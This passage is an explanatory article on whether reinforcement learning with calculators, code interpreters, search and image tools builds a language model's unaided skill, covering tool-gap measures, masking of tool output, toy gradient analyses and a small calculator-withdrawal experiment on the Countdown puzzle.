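# Whether tool-assisted success in reinforcement learning builds a model's own competence

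## What it means for a model to keep a skill after training with tools

Large language models are programs that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now train many of them on problems where the model may call an outside tool, such as a calculator, a code interpreter, a search engine, or a program that enlarges part of an image. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and an algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. Much of this training uses an outcome reward, a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Models trained this way generally do better with the tool, but a score obtained with the tool cannot show whether they also do better without it.

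### A puzzle with a calculator

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a language model on Countdown, a number puzzle. The model gets three or four numbers and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals a given target. While working on the puzzle, it can write a calculation between two markers. Software then pauses the model, computes the result and inserts it into the text before the model continues. A checking program gives full reward if the final expression is correct.

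In one puzzle, the model has to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. In the successful attempt that Xu and Wang print, it first subtracts 48 and then 46 from 99, multiplies the remaining 5 by 11, and rejects the result, 55, as too high. It then writes 48 − 46 = 2, 99 − 11 = 88 and 88 / 2 = 44, and rechecks these three steps. Only then does it send (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) to the calculator, which returns 44, and the model gives the expression as its answer.

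The model did nearly all of the work in this attempt. It chose what to compute, did the arithmetic, decided when to call the calculator and took the returned 44 as confirmation. The calculator only evaluated a finished expression whose value the model had already worked out, and the attempt would very probably have succeeded without it. If the model had sent 99 − 11 to the calculator before working it out, it would have offloaded the subtraction, meaning that it let a tool do a step it would otherwise have had to do itself. With a code interpreter, it could also have offloaded the search by writing a short program that tries every arrangement of the four numbers. All three approaches end in the same expression and earn the same reward.

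The model trained with the calculator solved this puzzle in 4 of 16 attempts. A counterpart trained without one failed all 16 and kept returning to subtractions such as 99 − 48. This comparison doesn't show that practice with a calculator improved the search itself, because the first model had its calculator during the test and had started from a version already fine-tuned on examples of calculator use. Sixteen attempts is also a small sample, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt would fail all sixteen almost one time in five.

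### How an outcome reward changes a model

At each training step, the model produces a group of attempts at each problem, which differ because generation is partly random, and a program scores every attempt. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, this score is typically 0 or 1 in mathematics and coding, where software can check correctness, and the scarcity of positive scores is a main difficulty. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting a baseline, roughly the model's expected score on that problem, from the attempt's score. It then makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

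The common algorithms differ mostly in the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) works without a value model, instead subtracting the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the successful one an advantage of +1 and each failure −1/3, while GRPO gives them about +1.73 and −0.58. If all four fail, both methods set every advantage to zero, so there is nothing to reinforce.

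When a model uses a tool, some of the text in an attempt comes from the tool. Trainers commonly leave those tokens out of the update, which is known as masking, and Xu and Wang do so too. The successful attempt above therefore reinforces the model's request to the calculator and whatever the model wrote after the result came back, but it does not train the model to produce the pasted-in "44".

### The measures

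Tool-free accuracy is a trained model's score when it is given no tools. Tool-available accuracy is the same model's score when it may call them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, take both scores at every checkpoint, a checkpoint being a saved state of the model during training, and subtract:

tool gap = tool-available accuracy − tool-free accuracy

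It follows that any change in tool-available accuracy since the start equals the change in tool-free accuracy plus the change in the tool gap. (Ma and colleagues further split the gap into gains and harms.)

An experiment in *PRIOR*, by Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), shows why it helps to split a gain in tool-available accuracy into the change in tool-free accuracy and the change in the tool gap, which is the difference between the two accuracies. They fine-tuned a model that reads images and text on demonstrations, many of them containing four or more tool calls, and then trained it by reinforcement learning with an image-zooming tool and a code interpreter. Tool-available accuracy rose from 43.5 to 66.2 per cent, nearly 23 points. Tool-free accuracy rose from 63.5 to 68.9 per cent, a little over 5 points. The other 17 points came from the tool gap, which narrowed from −20.1 to −2.7. The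 model had started out much worse with tools than without them, and during training it almost stopped calling them, with the share of test questions on which it made any call falling from about 51 to 5 per cent. A reader who saw only the tool-available figures might have concluded that the model was learning to use its tools.

Accuracy on a single attempt can also hide what a model is able to do occasionally. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given question with probability p on each independent attempt, then

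pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score averages this over the questions. At p = 0.05, pass@16 is already 0.56. If training raises p to 0.5, pass@1 grows tenfold while pass@16 can only climb from 0.56 to nearly 1. A large rise in pass@1 beside a small one in pass@16 therefore suggests that training made answers more reliable which the model could already find now and then. Xu and Wang saw this pattern, with their best method lifting pass@1 from 35.8 to 66.0 per cent and pass@16 only from 73.7 to 76.6, the calculator being available throughout. High values of k have a weakness of their own: where a question has few possible answers, a few hundred guesses will usually include the right one by luck.

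### Three questions that are easy to run together

Keeping a skill after training with tools can mean that the model's tool-free accuracy rose from its starting value, or that it is higher than it would have been after the same training without tools. If accuracy fell, a further question is whether the model lost the ability or just keeps calling a tool that is no longer available. Writers on the subject conflate these questions, although the answers can differ.

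To answer the question about training without tools, an experimenter needs a no-tool control, which is the same starting model trained on the same data for the same length of time but without tools. The figures in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Tool-available accuracy | Tool-free accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45% | 40% |
| After training with a calculator | 78% | 55% |
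| No-tool control | not tested | 61% |

Tool-free accuracy rose by 15 points, so the model has retained skill, meaning ability that it gained while training with tools and can use without them. But the same practice without a calculator would have raised accuracy by 21 points. On these figures, the calculator did not improve the model's own competence and may have held it back. If the control, which practised without the calculator, had reached only 48 per cent, the same 15-point rise would have supported the conclusion that the calculator helped.

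### Why a rise from the start is not enough

Tool-free scores can rise for reasons unrelated to tools, and sometimes for reasons that have little to do with learning the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, describes how researchers trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still dispute the cause. The prompt may explain part of the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, the fixed text placed around a question, sharply lowered the model's score before training. Much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to the template, and its final score was close to what it had scored before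 training without the template.

A control model trained without tools gets the same general practice, so comparing against it removes most of the effects of that practice. Hu and colleagues report that three differently prepared models gained between 5 and 8 points when tested without tools, which establishes that the models improved on their starting scores. But there was no control arm, so we can't tell how much the tools contributed to those gains.

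Ma and colleagues trained two models with a tool for cropping and enlarging images, and ran a control in which the same models trained without it. Tool-free accuracy rose steadily in both models trained with the tool. By their accounting, changes in tool-free accuracy made up over 70 per cent of the total change during training. After 200 steps, the models trained with the tool had tool-free accuracies of 0.636 and 0.681, compared with 0.644 and 0.678 for those trained without it. The two versions typically differed by nearly 0.02 at any one checkpoint, so the final differences are too small to favour either. The models would therefore have improved about as much without the tool. This undercuts the interpretation in *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which cites the result from the tool-trained models among its reasons for thinking that tools can serve as scaffolds for a model's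 own visual ability.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) compared two otherwise identical image-reasoning agents. The control, which could not use tools in training or testing, scored 58.1 per cent, about 1 per cent below the agent that could use tools and gradually stopped using them. The paper interprets this as a sign that early tool use had served as scaffolding. That may be right, but a difference this small is weak evidence unless each run is repeated several times.

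Cui and colleagues ran each arm four times and also compared the arms question by question. They took the questions that their model failed alone but answered once it was shown the tool's output, and measured the share that the tool-trained model solved without tools while the no-tool control still failed. Two models with equal total scores may differ on this measure because they have learned different things, or by chance, since two runs of one recipe rarely solve exactly the same questions. A fair comparison should therefore also count the questions that the control solves and the tool-trained model fails.

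The same experiment shows a limit on what any model could retain. In computation-bound cases, the tool only works on information the model already has, as a calculator does. In information-bound cases, the tool supplies something the model lacks, such as detail lost when software shrank a photograph to fit the model's input. By the end of training, Cui and colleagues' count was about 14 per cent for computation-bound questions, but it never rose above a noise level of about 2 per cent for information-bound ones.

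Even a careful control, trained without tools, usually matches the tool-trained model in number of training steps but not in training time, because steps with tools take longer. For Xu and Wang, 100 steps took 9.2 hours with the calculator and 5.7 hours without it. Their comparison also has a more common problem, which is that the tool-trained models still had the calculator when they were scored. It therefore measures how much having a calculator helps, but not how much skill the models keep without it.

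### Lost ability or leftover habit

When tool-free accuracy falls below its starting value, the score alone does not show why. A model scores zero on subtraction problems if it can no longer subtract, but also if it still can but writes a request to the calculator and never goes on to answer.

Training with tools can give a model a strong habit of relying on them, even when none are available. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on tasks that call for tools. They then asked it questions that require a particular tool, such as the current time in a named village, without supplying any tools. The model invented a tool or its output in 34.8 per cent of cases before training and 90.2 per cent afterwards. Its score on a standard test of following instructions fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, so a general breakdown does not explain the change.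 *StateAlign* (2026) also reports that some other agents trained by reinforcement learning beat their base model on tool-use tasks but more often call tools that are missing or irrelevant.

These tests measure the habit but not ability, since the right response to every question was to decline. Practice with tools does not fully explain the habit. When Yin and colleagues trained the model to call tools without first writing out its reasoning, the rate of invention reached only 41.4 per cent, and training on school mathematics without tools also raised it.

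A model's measured skill also depends on how the experimenter takes the tool away. Ma and colleagues tested the same two models with a prompt that mentioned no tool, and again with a prompt that described the tool while the software refused to run it. Average accuracy was lower with the second prompt, at 42.6 per cent instead of 48.4 for one model and 40.0 instead of 53.0 for the other. Each model had the same weights in both tests, so the difference can't be due to lost ability. A researcher who used only the second test might mistake the effect of the prompt for a forgotten skill.

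Several checks help distinguish a lost skill from a habit of calling the tool. An experimenter can count the failed attempts that contain a tool call with no reply, or remove every mention of the tool and test again. Pass@k is useful because a model that still finds the answer in a few attempts out of many has not lost the ability altogether. The experimenter can also briefly train the model further without the tool. If accuracy returns much faster than the model first acquired it, habit is the more likely explanation.

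### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theoretical work on outcome rewards can show which parts of an attempt the update strengthens, and so in which direction a skill should change, but measuring the size of the change requires experiments. Training experiments can in principle answer all three questions if they test the model without tools before and after training, include a no-tool control, and examine how failures happen.

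Testing a finished model with and without its tools measures the tool gap and little else, because outsiders rarely have the starting checkpoint or a control. A wide gap might mean that training eroded a skill, that training never built it, or that the tool supplies information the model lacks. A narrow gap is also ambiguous, because it can occur when a model has mastered the task or when it uses its tools poorly.

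A method meant to help a model keep more skill after training with tools needs two comparisons. If it beats ordinary training with tools, it may only have repaired damage done by that training. To show that the tool helped build the skill, it must also beat a no-tool control that received any extra supervision the method adds. Comparison with the model before training is weaker still. Cui and colleagues cite their model's lead over its starting model, at up to 256 attempts per question, as evidence of new ability, but ordinary training without tools might also have produced such a lead.

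## What an outcome reward can teach when a tool does part of the work

An outcome reward gives a whole attempt one score, regardless of how many steps it has or whether the model or a tool carried them out. Suppose a warehouse holds 347 boxes of 28 tins, 116 tins are damaged, and a model with a calculator has to find the number of good ones. The model writes that it should multiply the number of boxes by the tins in each and subtract the damaged ones. It sends 347 × 28 to the calculator, which returns 9716. The model then writes that there are 9,716 tins in all, subtracts 116 without the calculator and answers 9,600. The answer is correct, so the attempt scores 1. What the model learns from that score depends on which tokens the training update covers and how often the model practises each step.

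### The update and its mask

Let x be the problem, y_i the i-th token of an attempt, and y_<i everything before that token, including any text from the tool. The model gives y_i the probability π(y_i | x, y_<i). The common algorithms all refine the same basic policy-gradient update, which in one usual form moves the model's parameters in the direction

(A / M) × Σ m_i ∇ log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes the token more likely. A is the attempt's advantage. The mask m_i is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the tool returned it, and M is the number of tokens the model wrote.

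*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this mask in both PPO and GRPO to train a model that queries a search engine over Wikipedia. Both algorithms also clip the update to limit how far a single step moves a token's probability. The GRPO version also penalizes drift from a reference model, and the mask applies to that penalty too.

There is a mathematical reason for the mask. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and the probabilities of the tool's replies, so its logarithm is a sum:

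log P(attempt) = Σ log π(model's tokens) + Σ log P(tool's replies)

Changing the model's parameters does not change how a calculator answers a given request, so the gradient of the second sum is zero. The masked update is therefore the right estimate of how to raise the expected reward, apart from the division by M. Without the mask, the update would make the model more likely to write the tool's text itself when an attempt succeeded and less likely when it failed. If the model made a mistake in the final subtraction, it would become less likely to write 9716 after 347 × 28, although the product is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the result nonsense gradients and recommends building the mask segment by segment while the model generates the attempt, because the bookkeeping is easy to get wrong.

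Two experiments compared training with and without masking the retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 43.1 per cent with the mask and 34.3 without it across seven question-answering benchmarks. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains with simulated search results, found a smaller difference on a smaller model, 36.1 against 34.5, and no difference on two of the seven benchmarks. The models could search during testing in both experiments, so the scores suggest that masking helps a model learn to search, but they don't show whether the model would have learned more facts by training on the retrieved passages.

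### What each part of an attempt learns

For the warehouse problem, the mask divides the attempt like this.

| Part of the attempt | Who writes it | In the update? | What a success strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiply, then subtract the damaged tins" | Model | Yes | Choosing this plan for this kind of problem |
| The request 347 × 28 | Model | Yes | Calling the calculator here, with this request |
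| The result 9716 | Calculator | No | Nothing |
| "There are 9,716 tins in all" | Model | Yes | Reading the result and putting it to use |
| 9,716 − 116, and the answer | Model | Yes | Doing the subtraction and giving the answer |

The number 9,716 appears twice, and the second appearance counts toward the update. But the model writes it with the calculator's result already in its context, so the update strengthens copying. Producing 9,716 from 347 × 28 alone is a different prediction, which nothing in this attempt trains. The model did the subtraction itself, however, so a success makes it more likely to subtract the same way again.

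The same division holds for search. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains on the evidence that the model writes out after reading them, to improve how it selects and combines outside information. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that the documents are left out because training on them would encourage a small model to generate the external content instead of learning when and how to search. So developers mask retrieved text partly to keep the model from using capacity to learn it.

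Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, directly test what masked training leaves out. They trained models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, whose printed output serves as the tool's result. Ordinary masked GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success on 100 held-out tasks from 34.2 to 54.9 per cent. They also used 2,168 attempts by a larger model to test how well the trained model predicted what the terminal printed after each command, and found that GRPO had barely improved these predictions.

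When Shrivastava and colleagues added a second loss that trained the model to predict the terminal's output, the model's average error per token on attempts at the held-out tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07. This means the probability it assigned to a typical correct token rose from about 0.75 to about 0.93. Adding this loss differs from removing the mask because it trains the model on the terminal's actual output whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

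Not all tool output is worth predicting. A calculator's output follows from the request, so a model could in principle learn to produce it, but much of what a web page or a list of files contains can't be determined from the request. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) argues that the standard loss, −log p for a token of probability p, puts too much weight on such tokens, and uses 1 − p instead. For a token that the model gives a probability of 0.01, this reduces the size of the gradient with respect to the token's logit from 0.99 to about 0.01. Shrivastava and colleagues found that when they gave the prediction loss too much weight, some runs collapsed into attempts whose output was easy to predict but useless.

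### A toy model of two routes

The mask determines which skills an update can strengthen. How much practice each of those skills gets depends on the actions the model takes, as a hypothetical example with four probabilities shows.

Suppose that solving a problem takes a correct plan and one correctly executed step. The model plans correctly with probability p. It then calls the tool for the step with probability q, and otherwise does the step itself. The step succeeds with probability t when the model calls the tool, which includes writing a sound request and reading the reply, and with probability s when the model works alone. The expected reward is

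J = p[qt + (1 − q)s]

Differentiating J shows how much extra reward a small improvement in each quantity would bring, which is also how strongly training pushes on it:

- calling the tool: ∂J/∂q = p(t − s)
- the model's own step: ∂J/∂s = p(1 − q)
- planning: ∂J/∂p = qt + (1 − q)s

An outcome reward pushes the model to call a tool more often whenever the tool is more likely than the model to get a step right, even if the model is already fairly good at that step. Each extra call gives the model one less chance to practise the step itself. The tool does help the model learn to plan, because a good plan leads to a reward more often when a reliable tool carries it out.

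| Illustration with t = 0.9, s = 0.4 and p fixed at 0.5 | No tool (q = 0) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.4375 |
| Push on planning | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.875 |
| Push on the model's own step | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

As q rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the push on the model's own step falls tenfold and the push on planning rises from 0.65 to 0.875. Compared with the no-tool control (the column without a tool), a model that calls the tool 95 per cent of the time gets more than twice the push on planning and a twentieth of the push on its own step. Tool-free accuracy in this example is p × s, so it could end up above or below the control's, depending on which skill was limiting the model.

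*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same condition for calling a tool from a more general starting point. It gives each call a cost and shows that calling is optimal when the gain in the chance of a correct answer exceeds the extra cost, scaled by how much training weighs cost against correctness. An outcome reward ignores cost, so any gain is enough, even one in ten thousand, the paper's example. This result describes the best possible policy, but the push towards that policy is proportional to the gain, t − s, and random variation between attempts would swamp a push that small.

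How much the model learns at its own step also depends on how quickly it moves to the tool. Training adjusts a neural network's scores, which are then converted to probabilities. Under the usual conversion, the pushes above are multiplied by q(1 − q) for the choice of route and s(1 − s) for the model's own step. At q = 0.5 this gives 0.125p and 0.12p, which are nearly equal. If both were equally easy to change, the model would improve at the step while it was moving to the tool, and the reason to move would shrink as s approached t.

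In practice, the model's choice of route is probably easier to change than its skill at multiplication. Calling the calculator is a single habit that applies to every problem, whereas multiplication skill has to cover a vast number of digit combinations, most of which the model rarely meets. Many models also start with a high q. Xu and Wang's calculator model, for instance, had already been fine-tuned on examples of calculator use when its reinforcement learning began. In a model like that, the reward trains the model's own arithmetic only weakly from the first step.

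*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a related effect in reinforcement learning outside language models. It analyses agents whose current behaviour determines the data they learn from next. Under certain conditions, such an agent can in effect learn only one thing at a time, and its performance passes through a series of plateaus, even where learning in parallel would be better. Those agents could still move on to another skill when it offered further reward. But a tool substitutes for the model's own effort, so once the model relies on the tool, getting better at the step itself earns almost no further reward, and the model may never learn to do it.

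### When the tool supplies the signal

The push on planning matters most when unaided success is rare. Take a model that plans correctly a third of the time but executes the step correctly only 6 per cent of the time. Working alone, it solves 2 per cent of problems. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 0.15

In the other 85 per cent of groups, every attempt fails, all advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing, even though a third of its plans were right. A tool that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would raise the overall success rate to 30 per cent and the chance of at least one success in a group of eight to 1 − 0.7^8, or 94 per cent. Failure would also become a better sign of a bad plan, because the share of good plans that fail, and so get weakened or ignored, would drop from 94 per cent to 10 per cent.

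In the terminal experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model often solved the task in fewer than 15 per cent of its attempts. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that it therefore learned very little from most of the interaction. They had already limited the training set to tasks that GPT-5, a stronger model, had solved at least once in 16 attempts.

Suppose that training with the tool lifts correct planning from a third to 90 per cent but leaves the model's accuracy at doing the tool's step itself at 6 per cent. Overall accuracy is then 81 per cent with the tool and 5.4 per cent without it. The model has retained some skill, since 5.4 per cent is well above the original 2, but its accuracy without the tool stays low because it never practised the tool's step. If it now trained without the tool, 36 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, compared with 15 per cent at the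 outset. Practice with a tool could therefore make later practice without it more productive, even when accuracy without the tool has risen only slightly.

Cui and colleagues saw a similar early advantage in their image model. With tools, it learned faster and peaked higher than the control trained without them (0.76 against 0.72), but then it declined while the control kept improving. The tool gap peaked at 0.064 after 125 steps and shrank to 0.036. They take this as a sign that tool-free accuracy was catching up, and note that nothing in the objective requires the model to keep what it absorbs. A falling tool-available score would also narrow the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show how much the model absorbed.

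A tool can also make problems too easy to learn from. At a success rate of 99 per cent, all eight attempts succeed in 92 per cent of groups, and the advantages in those groups are again zero. The benefit to planning is greatest on problems that the model seldom solves alone but sometimes solves with the tool.

### Learning that crosses between routes

In the toy model, planning, calling the tool and doing the step each have separate parameters. A language model uses the same parameters for all three, so an update for one can improve or damage another.

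The tool-free accuracy of Ma and colleagues' image models rose steadily during training with a tool, which contradicts a strict version of the starving argument. This may be because the tool only crops and enlarges part of a picture, so the model still has to work out what the enlarged part shows. The model then practises much the same skill with the tool as without it, whereas a calculator leaves no multiplication for the model to do.

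Shrivastava and colleagues found a more surprising transfer when they took a model already trained with their combined method, switched off the reward, and trained it for 100 more steps only to predict the terminal's output. Nothing in this extra training favoured good commands over bad ones, yet success rose by 3.8 percentage points on one set of tasks and, after they discarded attempts with malformed commands, by 10.0 and 5.2 points on two others. On a fourth set it fell by 3.9 points. The gains are somewhat overstated because each is the best result reached during the extra training, but they suggest that learning to predict what a tool returns can change how a model acts. They don't show that practice at calling a tool improves the model's ability to do the tool's work, which is the transfer needed to improve a skill that gets too little training when the tool does that work.

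Some evidence suggests that training a model to use a tool may not teach it to predict the tool's output. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, which often precedes reinforcement learning and trains a model to imitate recorded attempts. They used 50,000 terminal sessions, in which the terminal's output made up about 45 per cent of the text. Early on, the gradients for imitating the commands and predicting the output pointed in similar directions, but they soon became nearly orthogonal. A small step along one then left the other loss almost unchanged, so practice at writing commands stopped helping with prediction. By the end, the model trained only on commands predicted the terminal's output worse than it had before training.

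A skill that goes unpractised because a tool does the work may stop improving, or it may get worse. In the toy model, it stays at the same level. Zhang and colleagues saw a decline during imitation, while Shrivastava and colleagues found hardly any change during reinforcement learning. If that contrast holds more widely, a model that loses an unpractised skill may lose most of it during fine-tuning on demonstrations of tool use, before training with the outcome reward begins. This is a guess based on two terminal experiments that used different data, and neither measured arithmetic or recall.

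Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on both commands and output. The two versions scored about the same after fine-tuning but differed after identical GRPO training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the version trained on both scored 7.2 per cent on single attempts at a hard set of terminal tasks, against 5.6 per cent for the other. With 8 billion parameters, it scored slightly lower on single attempts (11.0 per cent against 12.3) but higher when allowed 16 attempts (27.0 per cent against 23.6). What a model learns about its tool before reinforcement learning can therefore affect what it later gains from an outcome reward.

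### One reward for every step

GRPO gives every token that the model wrote in an attempt the same advantage. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, object that good, bad and unnecessary searches in the same successful attempt therefore receive identical reinforcement. A model with a search engine can fail because it breaks the question up badly, because the search misses the evidence, or because the model draws the wrong conclusion from good evidence (Wang, An and colleagues, 2025, *Erase to Improve*). A reward given only at the end does not distinguish between these errors, so the good steps in a failed attempt are penalized along with the bad ones.

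An outcome reward can penalise a lot of sound work. If an attempt has five independent steps, each correct 90 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the answer, then 41 per cent of attempts fail. In four out of five of those failures only one step was wrong, but the update also makes the four correct steps less likely.

The objection is easy to overstate, however, because an outcome reward does not favor a useless call on average. Over many attempts, a call that makes no difference to the outcome is as common in failures as in successes, so the baseline cancels the credit it gets in successes. In the toy model, the push on q is exactly zero when t equals s. But an outcome reward also puts no pressure on the model to drop a useless call, so whether the habit spreads or fades depends largely on chance or on what else the model is learning.

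Mixing easy and hard problems creates a stronger pressure towards unnecessary calls. Suppose half of the training problems are easy, with s = 0.95 and t = 0.93, and half are hard, with s = 0.1 and t = 0.6. The tool hurts slightly on easy problems and helps greatly on hard ones, for an average advantage of 0.24. A model that can't yet tell the two kinds apart will learn to call the tool on both. It could later learn to stop calling the tool on easy problems, but the pressure to stop is only 0.02 per unit of planning success, compared with 0.5 in favour of calling it on hard ones. Tool calls did become more frequent during training for both Jin and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, as we would expect from this pressure.

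PPO can do better in principle, because its value model estimates the chance of success at each token and can detect which step changed it. These estimates are often unreliable, and Kumar and colleagues instead give each segment of an attempt its own advantage. Shared credit affects retained skill mainly by adding noise, since training clearly reinforces a useful piece of the model's own reasoning only if that piece appears noticeably more often in successes than in failures. A reliable tool reduces that noise for the steps around it, which is another way it can help planning.

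### Predictions for calculators, solvers and search

A calculator almost always returns the right answer to a well-formed request. When the numbers are small, the model's own arithmetic is almost always right too, so an outcome reward barely favors one over the other. As the numbers get longer, the model makes more mistakes on its own, and the reward trains it to use the calculator instead. After training, tool-free accuracy should therefore rise on problems that are hard to set up but easy to compute, perhaps above that of a control model trained without the tool, but it should lag behind the control on problems with long multiplications. An average over a mixed benchmark could hide both effects, so a good test would vary the difficulty of the arithmetic separately from the difficulty of setting up the problem.

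A code interpreter can do more of the work than a calculator, and so can a solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints. In Countdown, a model with a calculator still has to find a promising combination of numbers. If a model with an interpreter writes a program that tries every combination, the reward strengthens its ability to describe the puzzle in code, which is of little use without the interpreter. Its tool-free accuracy should then improve less than it would from training with a calculator. But a model that worked out the puzzle itself and ran code only to check its answer would lose little practice. To predict what a model retains from training with code, an experimenter would therefore need to look at what its programs did.

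Search engines mostly supply information that the model lacks, and the mask keeps the retrieved text from becoming a training target. Rewarding successful attempts should make the model better at breaking up questions, writing queries and picking out evidence. The update also trains the model on the answer, so the shared parameters may absorb a little factual knowledge, but the model learns to write that answer with the evidence in its context. Accuracy without search should therefore improve mainly on questions where the model already knew the facts but failed to combine them. A control trained without search has to recall facts to earn any reward, so it should do better on facts that it remembers only occasionally. It cannot learn a fact it never held, because the update has nothing to reinforce when no attempt in a group contains the right answer.

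## Training with a calculator or code interpreter and testing without it

A model that relies on a calculator throughout training should score lower without it. Two students on a Stanford University computer science course tested this on a very small model, which solved 54 per cent of puzzles with its calculator and under 4 per cent without it.

### The withdrawal experiment

The students used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and the Countdown number puzzle. They started from a version of the model that already had some supervised training on the puzzle. It hardly ever called a calculator, even when the prompt showed it how, so they fine-tuned it on 4,900 correct solutions from a model 14 times larger, each containing at least one calculator call.

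They ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with RLOO from this common starting point in three ways. One model always had the calculator, and another, the no-tool control, never did. The third was trained with tool withdrawal, in which the chance that an attempt came with a working calculator fell linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 67 steps and stayed at 0 for the last 33. A correct expression earned a reward of 1 and a well-formed wrong answer earned 0.1, so this was nearly a pure outcome reward. The software masked the calculator's results.

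Each model then made 16 attempts at each of 50 new puzzles with the calculator and another 16 without it. The last row of the table shows a model trained without the calculator demonstrations or a tool.

| Training | Tool-free pass@1 | Tool-free pass@8 | Pass@1 with calculator | Pass@8 with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calculator | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.484 | 0.615 |
| Constant calculator | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.543 | 0.721 |
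| Calculator gradually withdrawn | 0.368 | 0.650 | 0.488 | 0.643 |
| No demonstrations, no calculator | 0.553 | 0.729 | 0.588 | 0.724 |

The 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.02 for the score of 0.036 and between 0.09 and 0.13 for the others. These margins account only for the choice of puzzles. The students trained each model once, so nobody knows how much the scores would change with a different random seed, and their course report has not been peer reviewed. Still, the tenfold difference between the constant-calculator model and the control is far too large to be explained by which 50 puzzles were chosen.

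### Habit or lost ability

About two thirds of the constant-calculator model's tool-free attempts contained a call to the unavailable calculator. The other models made no such calls. The students attribute the collapse to behaviour rather than lost capability, noting that the model still scored 0.543 with the calculator. But the calculator did the arithmetic, so that score shows only that the model could still choose useful calculations, not whether it could carry them out itself.

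The calls don't account for the whole fall either. Even if every success came from the 34 per cent of attempts that contained no call, the success rate among those attempts would be about 11 per cent (0.036 / 0.34), compared with 37 per cent for the control. Perhaps the model skipped the calculator mostly on puzzles it was going to fail anyway. If not, something besides the missing replies also lowered its success rate.

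One failed attempt that the students print shows both problems, the habit of calling the calculator and wrong arithmetic. The model has to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It sends 73 − 49 − 41 to the absent calculator, gets no reply, and then repeats a call containing just the number 17 until it runs out of room, having opened 135 calls and given no answer. The expression in the first call equals −17, although the students say that call had identified the correct value. The solution is 49 + 41 − 73. A working calculator would have returned −17, and the model might then have reversed the signs.

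The evidence also lacks a score for the model after the demonstrations and before reinforcement learning. By then the model had gone through 4,900 solutions six times, all of them with calculator calls, and it may already have performed very poorly without a calculator. If so, the demonstrations caused the collapse, and reinforcement learning with the calculator failed to repair it, while 100 steps of practice without a calculator succeeded.

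The simplest way to tell habit from lost ability would be to block the constant-calculator model from writing the marker that opens a calculator call and score it again on the same puzzles. If its score returned to about 0.37, habit would explain nearly all of the fall. If it stayed near 0.1, that would suggest weak arithmetic or weak planning without a calculator, although the block itself might disrupt the model's writing. Testing all the models and their common starting point on simple problems such as 99 − 48 would measure arithmetic more directly. A few steps of retraining without the tool would also help separate habit from lost ability.

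### What gradual withdrawal achieved

The model whose calculator was removed gradually did not collapse. Its tool-free pass@1 was 0.368, the same as the control's. Its pass@8 was higher (0.650 against 0.602), but the difference is well within the margin of error, and the students call it suggestive at most.

They put more weight on the training curve. Mean reward rose from 0.420 to 0.485 in the 33 steps after the calculator was completely removed, and they take this as the cleanest evidence of internalization. The withdrawal model was learning without a calculator during those steps, but it did not overtake the control, which had practised without one from the start.

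The result could support a more modest claim for early practice with a calculator. Averaged over the whole run, the model had a calculator in about a third of its attempts, so it reached the control's tool-free score with about a third less tool-free practice. If that held up over several runs, early practice with a calculator would be about as good for unaided skill as practice without one.

The students also say that the withdrawal model kept most of the constant-calculator model's gains when tested with a calculator. Their table hardly supports this, because the control had also learned to use a calculator from the demonstrations. With the calculator available, the constant-calculator model led the control by 0.059 on pass@1 and 0.106 on pass@8, while the withdrawal model led it by only 0.004 and 0.028. All four leads are smaller than the margins of error.

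The prompts also complicate the comparison slightly, because instructions for the calculator appeared during reinforcement learning only when the calculator was available. The withdrawal model therefore practised with the plain prompt, and the constant-calculator model never did. Some of the difference between 0.368 and 0.036 may come from familiarity with the plain prompt rather than from the gradual schedule. Training a model with the calculator available in a random third of attempts throughout would test whether the order of attempts with and without it matters.

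### The cost of the demonstrations

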